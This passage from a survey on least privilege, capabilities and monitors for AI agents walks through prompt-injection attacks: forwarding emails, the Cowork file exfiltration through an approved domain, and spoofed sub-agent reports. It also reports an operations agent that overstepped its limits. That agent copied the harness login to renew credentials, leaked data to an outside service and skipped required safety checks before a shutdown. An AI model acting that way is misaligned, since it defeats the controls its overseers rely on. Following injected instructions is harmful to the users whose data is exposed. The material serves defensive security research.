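3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. The new one allows calls that the old one did not, so it needs approval.
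4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The policy model proposes to allow Slack messages only to that name. The solver confirms that this removes permissions without adding any, so it takes effect at once.
5. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the policy model into proposing permission to send email, the solver again requires approval. If the approver refuses, Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent can still post its summary.

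If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, an update from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, a property called monotonic confinement. An update that adds any permission needs approval, even if it removes a hundred others.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on AgentDojo when GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies.

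| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy kept unchanged | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Progent's headline figure of 1.0% comes from the third setting, in which nobody could refuse an expansion. Monotonic confinement therefore contributed nothing to the result, which measures how well GPT-4o wrote and narrowed the rules. Refusing every expansion automatically did slightly better, and the human reviewer did best, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. They report that the agent stayed about as useful as without Progent and that only 6% of updates were expansions.

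On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the rate to 0%, because the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

The solver can determine whether a policy has expanded, but not whether it should have. The to-do list in step 2 and the attack in step 5 both arrive as text in an email, and both lead to an expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could make Progent's update step relax its limits. The solver prevents this only if someone is willing to refuse the expansion.

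Automatic narrowing carries a smaller risk. After step 2, the agent may send Slack messages to anyone. If hostile text in step 4 made the policy model limit messages to the attacker's account instead of the user's, the solver would accept the change, because messages to that account were already allowed. The agent could then send its summary only to the attacker.

### Conseca's policy from trusted context

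Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), avoids hostile updates by writing the whole policy before the agent reads anything. A policy model writes it from the user's request, the tools' documentation, and whatever other context the developer trusts. In the prototype, this context included email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails or files. The policy lists the calls the agent may make and the acceptable arguments, with reasons a person can check.

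In one experiment, researchers tested a Linux agent running Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email. The researchers also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
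| No changes to anything | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. No fixed policy in the test could make this sensible distinction, but one planted email is too little evidence to estimate how often Conseca would stop an attack.

In the lost tasks, Conseca blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the agent then failed to find another way. A minimal set of permissions that would be enough for a perfect agent may therefore be too small for a real one.

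A policy model can also make mistakes without an attacker. In one published example, the rule for recipients checks for "@work.com" but does not require the address to end there, so it would accept an address at "work.com.example.org", which could belong to an outsider. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language, partly to avoid the complexity of such text patterns.

Conseca cannot predict which actions a request such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email" will require, because its policy model never reads the email. CaMeL has the same limit, and a better rule language would not remove it.

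### MiniScope's calculated minimum

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of permissions instead of prompting a model for it. It uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without their password. Services such as Gmail and Google Calendar divide their operations into OAuth scopes, and each scope authorises a published list of operations.

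The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to use. Each scope *s* has a cost *c*(*s*), which is the number of operations it authorises. The variable *x*(*s*) is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if not. MiniScope minimises

Σ *c*(*s*) · *x*(*s*),

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each operation in the plan.

Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately does not always give the minimum. Suppose a plan needs operations *a* and *b*, and an invented service offers three scopes:

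- Scope 1 authorises *a* and *c*.
- Scope 2 authorises *b* and *d*.
- Scope 3 authorises *a*, *b* and *c*.

The narrowest scopes for *a* and *b* are 1 and 2, which have a combined weight of 4 and also grant *c* and *d*, which the task doesn't need. Scope 3 covers both *a* and *b* with a weight of 3, and the only unneeded operation it grants is *c*. Such choices are common, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one route.

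Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When they asked language models to choose the scopes, proprietary models chose the minimum scopes in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time and revealed six existing connections between assistants and services that had more access than they needed.

However, MiniScope calculates the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from the minimum for the user's request. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to change the plan so that the agent also deletes the email. MiniScope correctly determines that the new plan needs full access to Gmail and asks the user to grant it. The attack fails only if the user finds the permission request odd and refuses.

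Scopes are also coarse. One that lets the agent send email lets it write to anyone, whereas Progent and Conseca can restrict the recipient.

### Whether a model can write its own limits

The three systems give different parts of the decision to a model.

| | Progent | Conseca | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model decides | The rules and their updates | The rules, once | The plan |
| Untrusted text can influence that decision | After the first policy | Only through context wrongly trusted | Yes |
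| Finest limit | Arguments of a call | Arguments of a call | A service's scope |
| Protection if the model is fooled | Approval of expansions | None for that task | Approval of new scopes |

In all three, ordinary code enforces the policy the model writes. This is safer than having a model judge each action as it happens. If the policy forbids an action, an attacker gains nothing by repeating it within the same task. But each new task gives the attacker a new policy to test, and some of those policies will contain mistakes.

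The security of a policy depends heavily on what the model writing it has read. If the model has read only trusted text, it can still make mistakes, but an attacker cannot choose them. Progent's first policy, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's request alone, stopped most attacks. With other policy models and automatic approval of updates, the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models, asked to infer a task's permissions, omitted some that it needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter might reduce the excess permissions, but it would probably also make the model omit more of what the task needs. It is safer to place fixed rules above the generated ones. Progent lets an organisation permanently forbid certain calls, and no generated policy can restore them.

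These systems are hard to compare more closely because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends reporting wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and the added delay, as well as the number of attacks stopped. None of the three evaluations reports all of these.

### When the task changes after the agent has read untrusted text

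Christodorescu and colleagues ask what should happen when the user who asked for a comment on issue 745 then asks for a summary. The secure choice is to clear the agent's context and write a new policy, but this erases the agent's record of its earlier work. If the agent keeps its context, its permissions have to change while that context may contain text written by strangers. They regard this as an open research problem and recommend policy languages in which a program can work out how each change affects the agent's overall privilege. Progent's solver does this for a single update.

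In this order, the main danger is a right that outlasts its purpose. The agent no longer needs to write comments once it opens the thread, so the harness should withdraw that right beforehand. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that withdraws rights in this way. If a task starts in one file and later reaches a second, PORTICO grants access to the second file when the work gets there and withdraws it when that step ends. The agent may request only access that the task's rules already list. Checking each call correctly does not ensure least privilege over a whole task, which *CreepScope* (2026) points out is a different property.

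The reverse order is harder, as when the agent has summarised the thread and the user then asks it to post a comment. A policy model that reads only this new request can safely allow writing in the comment box of issue 745, and the monitor will still block access to the project's settings. The stranger's text may influence the wording of the comment, but not where the agent can post it.

Suppose the user says, "Fix the problem she mentions in her last comment." The meaning of this request depends on what the stranger wrote. A policy model has to read the thread to determine which rights the repair needs, but reading it exposes the model to injection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody has tested separation designs and run-time policy checks in software projects, where documentation often contains real commands. It treats deriving permissions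 from the developer's task as a research goal. For instance, a request to fix a failing test should not let the agent change the system that builds and releases the software.

One partial answer is to set an upper limit on the agent's rights before any untrusted text arrives. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets this limit for a whole coding task before the project's text or any tool output is available. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes that people write the limit as a template, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel". During a run the agent's rights can only shrink, and broader rights require a new task.

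Permission templates suit work that repeats every night, because the number of templates depends on the number of different tasks, not the number of runs. Owners can also use the logs to improve a template. A permission that goes unused across many successful runs is probably unnecessary. Repeated refusals are weaker evidence that a template is too strict, since an attacker can keep attempting a forbidden action until it looks routine. Templates help little with requests nobody has made before.

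### Asking the user

Progent and MiniScope both leave the hardest decisions to the user, through an approval prompt. The user can then grant a right when the task appears to need it. This is a reasonable way to approximate the minimal set of rights if the user knows what the task requires and reads the prompt.

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before every file change, shell command or network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The loss of attention is more worrying than the high approval rate, which may only reflect that most requests from a well-behaved agent deserve approval.

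Adding an operating-system sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox settles routine questions in advance, such as whether the agent may write inside the project folder. This uses people's attention better than asking them to approve each write, although the figure does not show whether they answered the remaining prompts more carefully.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They watch for work going wrong instead of judging each step. Anthropic warns that this kind of supervision becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

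Phone permissions have had similar problems for longer. Drawing on Android research, Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that developers can abuse the permissions they receive and that people may grant too many because they want to use the app. Agents make the second problem worse because a phone user answers a few questions about an app with one purpose, while an agent may need different rights for every task.

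MiniScope nevertheless borrows the phone's permission choices, letting users allow a scope always, once or for the current session, or refuse it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user's habits. Choosing "always allow" reduces interruptions but restores excess privilege, because a right granted for one task remains available in all later ones. The simulation measures only how often MiniScope prompts users, since Zhu and colleagues assume that users decide correctly.

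### Microsoft's operations agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, the Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe how it behaved over a year of use. Four incidents changed its design, and none involved an attacker.

| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|
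| When its access to GitHub expired, it copied the login procedure from the harness's source code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials | The harness and the credentials moved outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs |
| Unable to read a screenshot, it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the internet | The network now blocks all destinations except approved ones |
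| It found a customer's secret in a project and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it | A filter, still on trial, removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it |
| It shut down a virtual machine after three of five required safety checks, because the logging service had failed and it remembered a similar case | An independent guard, still in development, judges the operation, its target and the evidence |

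Microsoft already used narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval. Its engineers concluded that these were not enough, because the agent could reach some of the systems that enforced them. They now build the limits into the environment where the agent's commands run. A tool that needs to log in receives a placeholder, which a program outside the virtual machine exchanges for a real credential. Each placeholder works for only one call, to one destination and for one operation.

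The agent can currently read freely, but every change needs a person's approval, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, since restarting a test machine requires the same approval as restarting a critical database. The company wants the guard to let low-risk changes proceed automatically.

The shutdown is the hardest incident to handle with least privilege. The task required the right to shut down machines, so that right was not excessive in the usual sense. But the agent should have received it only after all five checks passed. The minimal set of privileges can therefore depend on evidence gathered during a task as well as on the user's request.

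Microsoft explains how failures occur but gives no rates of error or successful attack. It also acknowledges gaps, including one its engineers recently found that let the agent perform a blocked action through an unchecked channel.

### Least autonomy

Several agents together may be able to do a great deal even though each one's permissions look modest. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege misses this because it examines one identity at a time. Suppose a support agent can only edit tickets, and a finance agent reads those tickets and can also open payroll records. Anyone who controls the support agent may be able to influence what the finance agent does with payroll. An agent can also have power without access, for example if it approves other agents' access requests.

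Parisel's theory, published in July 2026, measures how far such influence could extend. It arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the company at the top, departments below it and individual resources at the bottom. Two different resources *u* and *v* are further apart if their closest common group is higher in the tree. If that group is at depth *D*, counting the top as 0, the distance between them is

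*d*(*u*, *v*) = *F* · 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Parisel calls this distance the blast radius.

Suppose the tickets belong to the support department and the payroll records to finance. Their closest common group is the whole company, so *D* = 0. With a multiplier of 1.5, the distance is 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. If the second agent could read only ordinary support documents, *D* would be 1, the multiplier would be 1, and the distance would be 1 × 1/8, or about 0.13.

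In the theory, an arrow then runs from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something the second can read, or the two must be able to communicate directly. The largest distance between the resources involved must also be at least a threshold the company chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, the support agent has an arrow to the finance agent in the first case but not in the second. An agent's effective autonomy includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

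A company can use this theory before deployment to find combinations that need an approval step or narrower permissions. The theory does not show that one agent will influence another, and Parisel describes it as a complement to ordinary access control. The results also depend on the multipliers and threshold, which are matters of judgement. A low threshold could connect almost every agent in a company, while a high one could leave out the connection an attacker uses.

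## The confused deputy and capability-based permissions

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. In Parisel's example, the support agent is not allowed to open payroll records but may be able to influence an agent that is. The best-known remedy is to replace ordinary permissions with capabilities, which are tokens that both name an object and grant the right to use it.

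### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote statistics on the use of language features to a file in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records.

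Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user had learned the name of the billing file, and the following happened:

1. The user ran the compiler and gave "(SYSX)BILL" as the name of the output file.
2. The compiler passed this name to the operating system and requested permission to write.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
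4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records and destroyed them.

The operating system applied its access rules correctly, because the compiler had the right to write to that file. But the compiler's authority came from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and it needed each for a different job. A request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify that it was using the user's authority for the debugging output.

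Hardy considered adding a check to the compiler but found no good one. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing to write to SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and refusing to write to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written and became unsafe only when somebody added the licence.

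Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This worked for the compiler, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

### Authority that a program uses without choosing it

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises but does not select, and compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Unix file permissions work like this. When Ana's editor opens her thesis, it supplies a file name but no credential, and the kernel decides whether to allow access by checking which user the process runs as. A coding agent that Ana starts has the same ambient authority over every file she owns.

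Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in an important way beyond storing the access matrix by column or by row. With access lists, a program needs a name for the object, and the name and the right to use the object can come from different sources. In Hardy's case, the user supplied the name and the licence supplied the right. With a capability, whoever designates the object must also supply the right to use it.

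If Tymshare had used capabilities, the staff would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler would have used the staff's capability to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output. Knowing the billing file's name would not have helped the user, who had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

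A holder can also narrow a capability before passing it on, for example by removing the right to write. Taking it back is harder, since the recipient already has it. Miller and colleagues describe a solution from 1974, in which Ana gives Ben a capability for a forwarder, a small object that relays his requests to her thesis, and keeps a separate capability that switches the forwarder off. When she uses it, Ben loses access, and so does anyone he has passed his capability to.

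### Capabilities added to Unix

A Unix file descriptor is nearly a capability. A process cannot forge one but can pass it to another process, as OpenSSH's monitor does when it hands over a terminal. However, even a descriptor opened only for reading lets a process attempt to change the file's permissions.

Robert Watson, who had broken the system-call wrappers, later worked with Anderson and colleagues on a remedy for the operating system FreeBSD. *Capsicum* wraps each descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 rights it grants. A process can make a new capability from an old one only if the new rights are a subset of the old. The kernel checks these rights in the one function that turns a descriptor's number into a reference to the file, so there are few places where a programmer could forget the check.

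Capabilities alone would do little to restrict a process that could still open any file by name. Capsicum adds a "capability mode", which removes access to shared sets of names, such as file paths and process numbers. A process cannot leave this mode, and any process it starts inherits it. A process in this mode with a capability for the folder `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` inside that folder, but not `/etc/passwd` or `../etc/passwd`. Capsicum refuses any path containing "..", because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise rearrange the folders while the kernel was checking the path.

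Watson and colleagues needed about ten lines of code to confine tcpdump, a network-monitoring program with a history of security flaws, and about 100 for the Chromium browser. But a programmer first has to work out which files and connections the program needs, which is much harder for a general-purpose agent.

### Prompt injection and the deputy

Li and colleagues describe prompt injection as the confused deputy "in the original sense". An agent holds Ana's authority, and text on a web page leads it to use that authority for the page's author. The kernel receives a request from Ana's process and allows it, as Tymshare's system allowed the compiler's request.

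The agent is easier to exploit than the compiler was. Tymshare's user needed an account and could influence only the name of one file. The author of a web page may influence which tool the agent calls, which object it uses and what it writes, all without an account on Ana's machine.

One agent can also be another's deputy. In the smart-lock attack that Ji and colleagues tested, the malicious search agent had no tool for unlocking doors, so it relied on the lock agent's authority by asking it to unlock the door. They found that an honest search agent would make the same request if a search result contained the instruction.

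### A leak through an approved domain

The incident that exposed Anthropic's own network filter was of this kind. Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could connect only to a list of approved domains. One of them was `api.anthropic.com`, which the product needs to reach the model. Anthropic describes an attack that an outside party reported:

1. The attacker got a file into the user's workspace. It contained hidden instructions and an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to an account. This key belonged to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
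2. Claude followed the instructions. It read other files in the workspace and sent them to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key.
3. The network filter checked the destination, found `api.anthropic.com` on the list, and let the request through.
4. The service accepted the key and stored the files in the attacker's account.

Claude was allowed to read the files, the destination was on the list, and the key was valid. No check compared the owner of the files with the owner of the account that received them.

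Anthropic had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now considers each entry a capability grant, because approving a domain approves every function available there. An entry meant for running the model also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Similarly, approving a code-hosting site so that an agent can download software may also let it publish files there. Capsicum can withhold any of about 60 rights from a descriptor, but a domain list can only allow or block an entire domain.

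The attacker's key also resembled a capability, since it identified an account and granted the right to write to it. The key could enter the sandbox because it was ordinary text. Miller and colleagues distinguish between systems that keep capabilities separate from data and systems in which a capability is only a string of bits. In the second kind, anyone who can send data can also send a capability. A document can contain a working API key but not a working Capsicum descriptor.

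To close this route, a proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's own token. It rejects any other key and blocks request headers that would make the server fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because the server cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

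This puts the check closer to the agent than a filter outside the machine would be. The fix also covers only Anthropic's service. Any other approved domain where strangers can open accounts may have the same weakness.

### What a sub-agent inherits

Coding agents often start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Li and colleagues found that a sub-agent in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. This held in all 45 runs, across nine combinations of product and permission mode. A sub-agent that Ana's agent starts only to look up references therefore has as much power over her files as its parent.

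Unix processes also inherit their parent's user identity by default, but the parent can restrict a child before it runs untrusted code. Much agent software offers no such option. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limits delegated authority by default. The frameworks do not claim to provide this protection. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, does better because it ties each access token to one server, but it has no way to narrow a token when one agent hands work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product for this problem.

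Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than a raw web page, even though the report may repeat the page's instructions. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent put a false sender label in its report. Claude Code rewrote the label, and Gemini CLI quoted the report so that the label could not pass as real. In Codex CLI, the false label was indistinguishable from a real one, though the researchers did not test whether it changed the main agent's behavior.

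### Narrowing rights at each handover

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that giving a sub-agent an API key or an open tool session violates least privilege. It proposes tokens, based on existing designs such as macaroons, that each participant can restrict further before passing them on.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, show how macaroons could work between agents. Suppose an employee asks for the salary of a project's leader. A coordinating agent delegates part of the work to a manager agent, which delegates the database lookup to a third agent. The company's login service holds a secret key *k* and issues the first token. Each restriction then changes the token's signature:

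*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "request 123")

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "projects only")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read only")

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The coordinating agent adds "projects only" and passes on the resulting code, *s*₁. The manager uses *s*₁ as the key to add "read only" and passes on *s*₂. The database agent could add another restriction by using *s*₂ as the key, but to remove "read only" it would need *s*₁, which it never received and cannot calculate. The login service knows the original key, *k*, so it can recompute the chain and detect any change.

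An agent can narrow the permissions a macaroon grants without contacting the login service, which made the operation about 30 times faster than the standard method of requesting a new token.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, keep the grants in a monitor outside the agents. Each grant records a purpose, the labels of the data its holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further times the holder may delegate. If *L* is the set of labels, *O* the operations, *S* the destinations and *d* the remaining depth, the monitor creates a child grant only when

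*L*(child) ⊆ *L*(parent), *O*(child) ⊆ *O*(parent), *S*(child) ⊆ *S*(parent) and *d*(child) < *d*(parent).

The child agent's purpose must also fall within the parent's. For example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract may delegate the formatting to a child agent. The child may transform the text and return it to the user, but may not send it anywhere else. If the contract contains an instruction to send the text to an outside address, the monitor blocks the transfer.

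Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, so any sub-agent still waiting in a queue when the user stops the task loses its permissions too. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cancelled sub-agents that tried to continue and five active ones that tried to send the wrong data to an approved destination. A fixed list of approved tools allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard blocked them all. *AgentCap* (2026) applies a similar rule to signed tokens and rechecks every link in the chain at each use.

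Dantuluri and Sundi measured how many of the 8,100 possible actions in a simulated company a compromised sub-agent could perform. It could perform all of them with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed tokens, exactly those its sub-task included. The drop follows from how the simulation assigned rights, so it is not evidence about real companies. But it does illustrate how narrowed tokens can keep the potential damage from growing with the size of the company.

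Narrowing prevents an agent from gaining rights, but someone still has to choose the right ones at the start. Veski and colleagues match the user's request against a catalogue of permissions before any agent runs. The permissions they retrieve include all those the request needs in about 90% of cases, but may also include some it doesn't need. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the first grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor worked perfectly.

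These designs are also new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing permissions at each handover as an intuition found in a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### Choosing among valid capabilities

A program that uses capabilities can still be a confused deputy if it tries every capability it holds until one works, and Miller and colleagues do not claim otherwise. To avoid confusion, the program has to remember why it received each one.

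In Hardy's repaired compiler, the code would determine which capability each operation uses. The line that writes statistics always uses the statistics capability, and user input cannot change that line. A language model instead selects a capability for each tool call after reading text that may come from strangers.

Suppose Ana gives her agent one capability to read her supervisor's comments and another to write to a folder she shares with Ben. Instructions on a web page could cause the agent to copy the comments into the folder. Capabilities would not prevent this, because the agent would use only those Ana gave it, on the objects they name. The agent still could not open her private keys, because she gave it no capability for them.

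Fixing the plan in advance, as CaMeL does, restores some of the compiler's reliability, but it does not fix every function argument. Ji and colleagues asked CaMeL to give the user's daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the correct steps, but the message also contained an injected instruction with the attacker's ID, and CaMeL gave the attacker access instead. The permission to admit guests specified the door but not the guest, whose ID was only a name, like the filename "(SYSX)BILL".

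Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the data leaks that remain when an agent stays within the permissions it was granted. They ran 45 attacks on teams of agents that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Without protection, 38 leaked data. With DelegateGuard, nine did, all in a code review task where the agent had details of an undisclosed security flaw and was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read.

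They also prove that no monitor of this type can close the gap. DelegateGuard checks the actor, purpose, labels, operation and destination, but not the content. A harmless comment and one that reveals the flaw can match on all of these, so a monitor that allows one must allow the other. The proof holds for any model, though a better one might leak less often.

In a related test, a monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak. But it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending the secret to people who were allowed to see it.

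### Whether a model can stop being confusable

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable", unlike classical confused deputies, which developers can repair.

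David C's claim is compatible with the view of Li and colleagues that decades of operating-system defences apply to prompt injection. Those defences limit what a confused program can do, whereas he doubts that anyone can prevent the confusion itself. His claim is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, and he says only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be properly fixed. Newer models already resist injections far more often than older ones.

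David C advises developers to limit a system's actions with ordinary code, and to reconsider using a model if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While Ana's agent reads a stranger's email, it would have only the rights she would give the stranger, so an injected instruction could not make it do anything the stranger wasn't already allowed to do.

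The rule resembles Biba's milder integrity model. Like SEAgent's policy against injection, it would stop the agent from replying to a stranger's message once the agent had read it. Ana would have to restore the right to reply herself, and the model writing the reply would still have read the stranger's text.

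## What a working monitor still cannot prevent

An agent can still cause harm even if the monitor covers every path, applies its rules without error, and cannot be altered by the agent. No monitor can enforce certain kinds of rules, and actions that break no rule can still do damage.

### Three kinds of rule

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a forbidden step. Kernels, firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor can base its decisions on the steps the program has taken and the step it is about to take, but not on what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data.

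Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some specified bad thing never happens. A violation shows at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. In symbols, let *P* be the set of runs that the rule allows, and let *σ* be a run that breaks it. There must be a step *i* such that, for every possible continuation *τ*,

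*σ*[1..*i*] *τ* ∉ *P*,

where *σ*[1..*i*] means the first *i* steps of the run.

Ana might want her agent to follow these three rules:

| Rule | Does a violation show at a definite step? | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Send no email after reading a secret file | Yes, when the agent tries to send | Block the email |
| Eventually reply to my supervisor | No, because the reply may still come | Block other actions, but not produce a reply |
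| Do what I meant | Only after somebody specifies what she meant | Enforce the specification |

The first rule is a safety property, and the monitor has to store only whether the agent has read the file. But the rule is stricter than Ana's aim of keeping the secret from leaking, because it also blocks an email that says only "see you tomorrow".

Schneider explains why some of this loss is unavoidable. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the email would have contained if the secret had been different, but a monitor can observe only the run that actually happens. It can therefore prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs. This is part of the reason agents become less useful under information-flow control.

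The second rule is not a safety property, because an agent that has not replied yet may still do so. A one-hour deadline would let the monitor detect a violation but not prevent it, because the monitor cannot stop time from passing, and stopping the agent would only ensure that it never replies.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor could enforce this rule by holding each payment until the agent produces the confirmation, then releasing both. It cannot enforce the rule if it has to allow or block each payment immediately, because the confirmation may never follow a payment it allows, and blocking the payment also stops an agent that would have confirmed.

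The third rule is not yet defined in terms of individual steps. If Ana asks for a tidier folder, deleting her old drafts may be what she wanted or a disaster, and the tool calls are the same in both cases. Ordinary code can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, but Ray points out that a ban on emailing personal information depends on meaning. Someone or something has to judge whether each email contains any, and in practice this is usually a model, so the monitor is subject to the model's mistakes.

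A monitor also depends on its record of the run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded attacks through formal monitors and found that the record's contents mattered as much as what the rule language could express. Rules that used timing or relationships between events could make finer distinctions, but they relied on parts of the record that an attacker could write.

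### A leak that no single run reveals

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that a monitor cannot detect from one run. Suppose Ana asks her agent to arrange a meeting. The agent is allowed to reveal when she is free, but not why she is busy. She is free on Tuesday and Thursday. If an ordinary meeting fills her Monday, the agent offers Tuesday. If a confidential job interview fills it, the agent offers Thursday. Either offer on its own shows only a day when Ana is free, but the agent's choice of day depends on why she is busy on Monday.

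Both offers are acceptable on their own, since Ana is free on both days. But the choice between them depends on the interview, so someone who knows the pattern can learn about it from the offer. Let *c* and *c*′ be two possible calendars, and let *D*(*c*) be the part that the agent may use, which here is the list of free days. Ana's rule then requires that

if *D*(*c*) = *D*(*c*′), then offer(*c*) = offer(*c*′).

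This rule applies to pairs of runs, so a single run can never break it. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations, however intelligent it is. Nine language models approved the actions almost without exception when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they received both runs together. None of the six existing agent monitors that the researchers surveyed compares runs.

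Comparing runs is also hard because a model's choices vary at random. One pair of different offers is weak evidence, so an auditor needs many runs to find a pattern. In this example, it is easier to give the agent only the list of free days, because its offers cannot depend on an interview it has no information about.

Some combined harms are easier to catch. In 22 of 60 runs of another experiment, an agent made disclosures that were each acceptable but together exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference. One that tracked the combined effect prevented every case. This is possible because the disclosures first exceed consent at a definite step.

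### When rights can change

The access matrix shows who has which rights now, but Ana may want to know whether a right she gives away today could later reach a stranger. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

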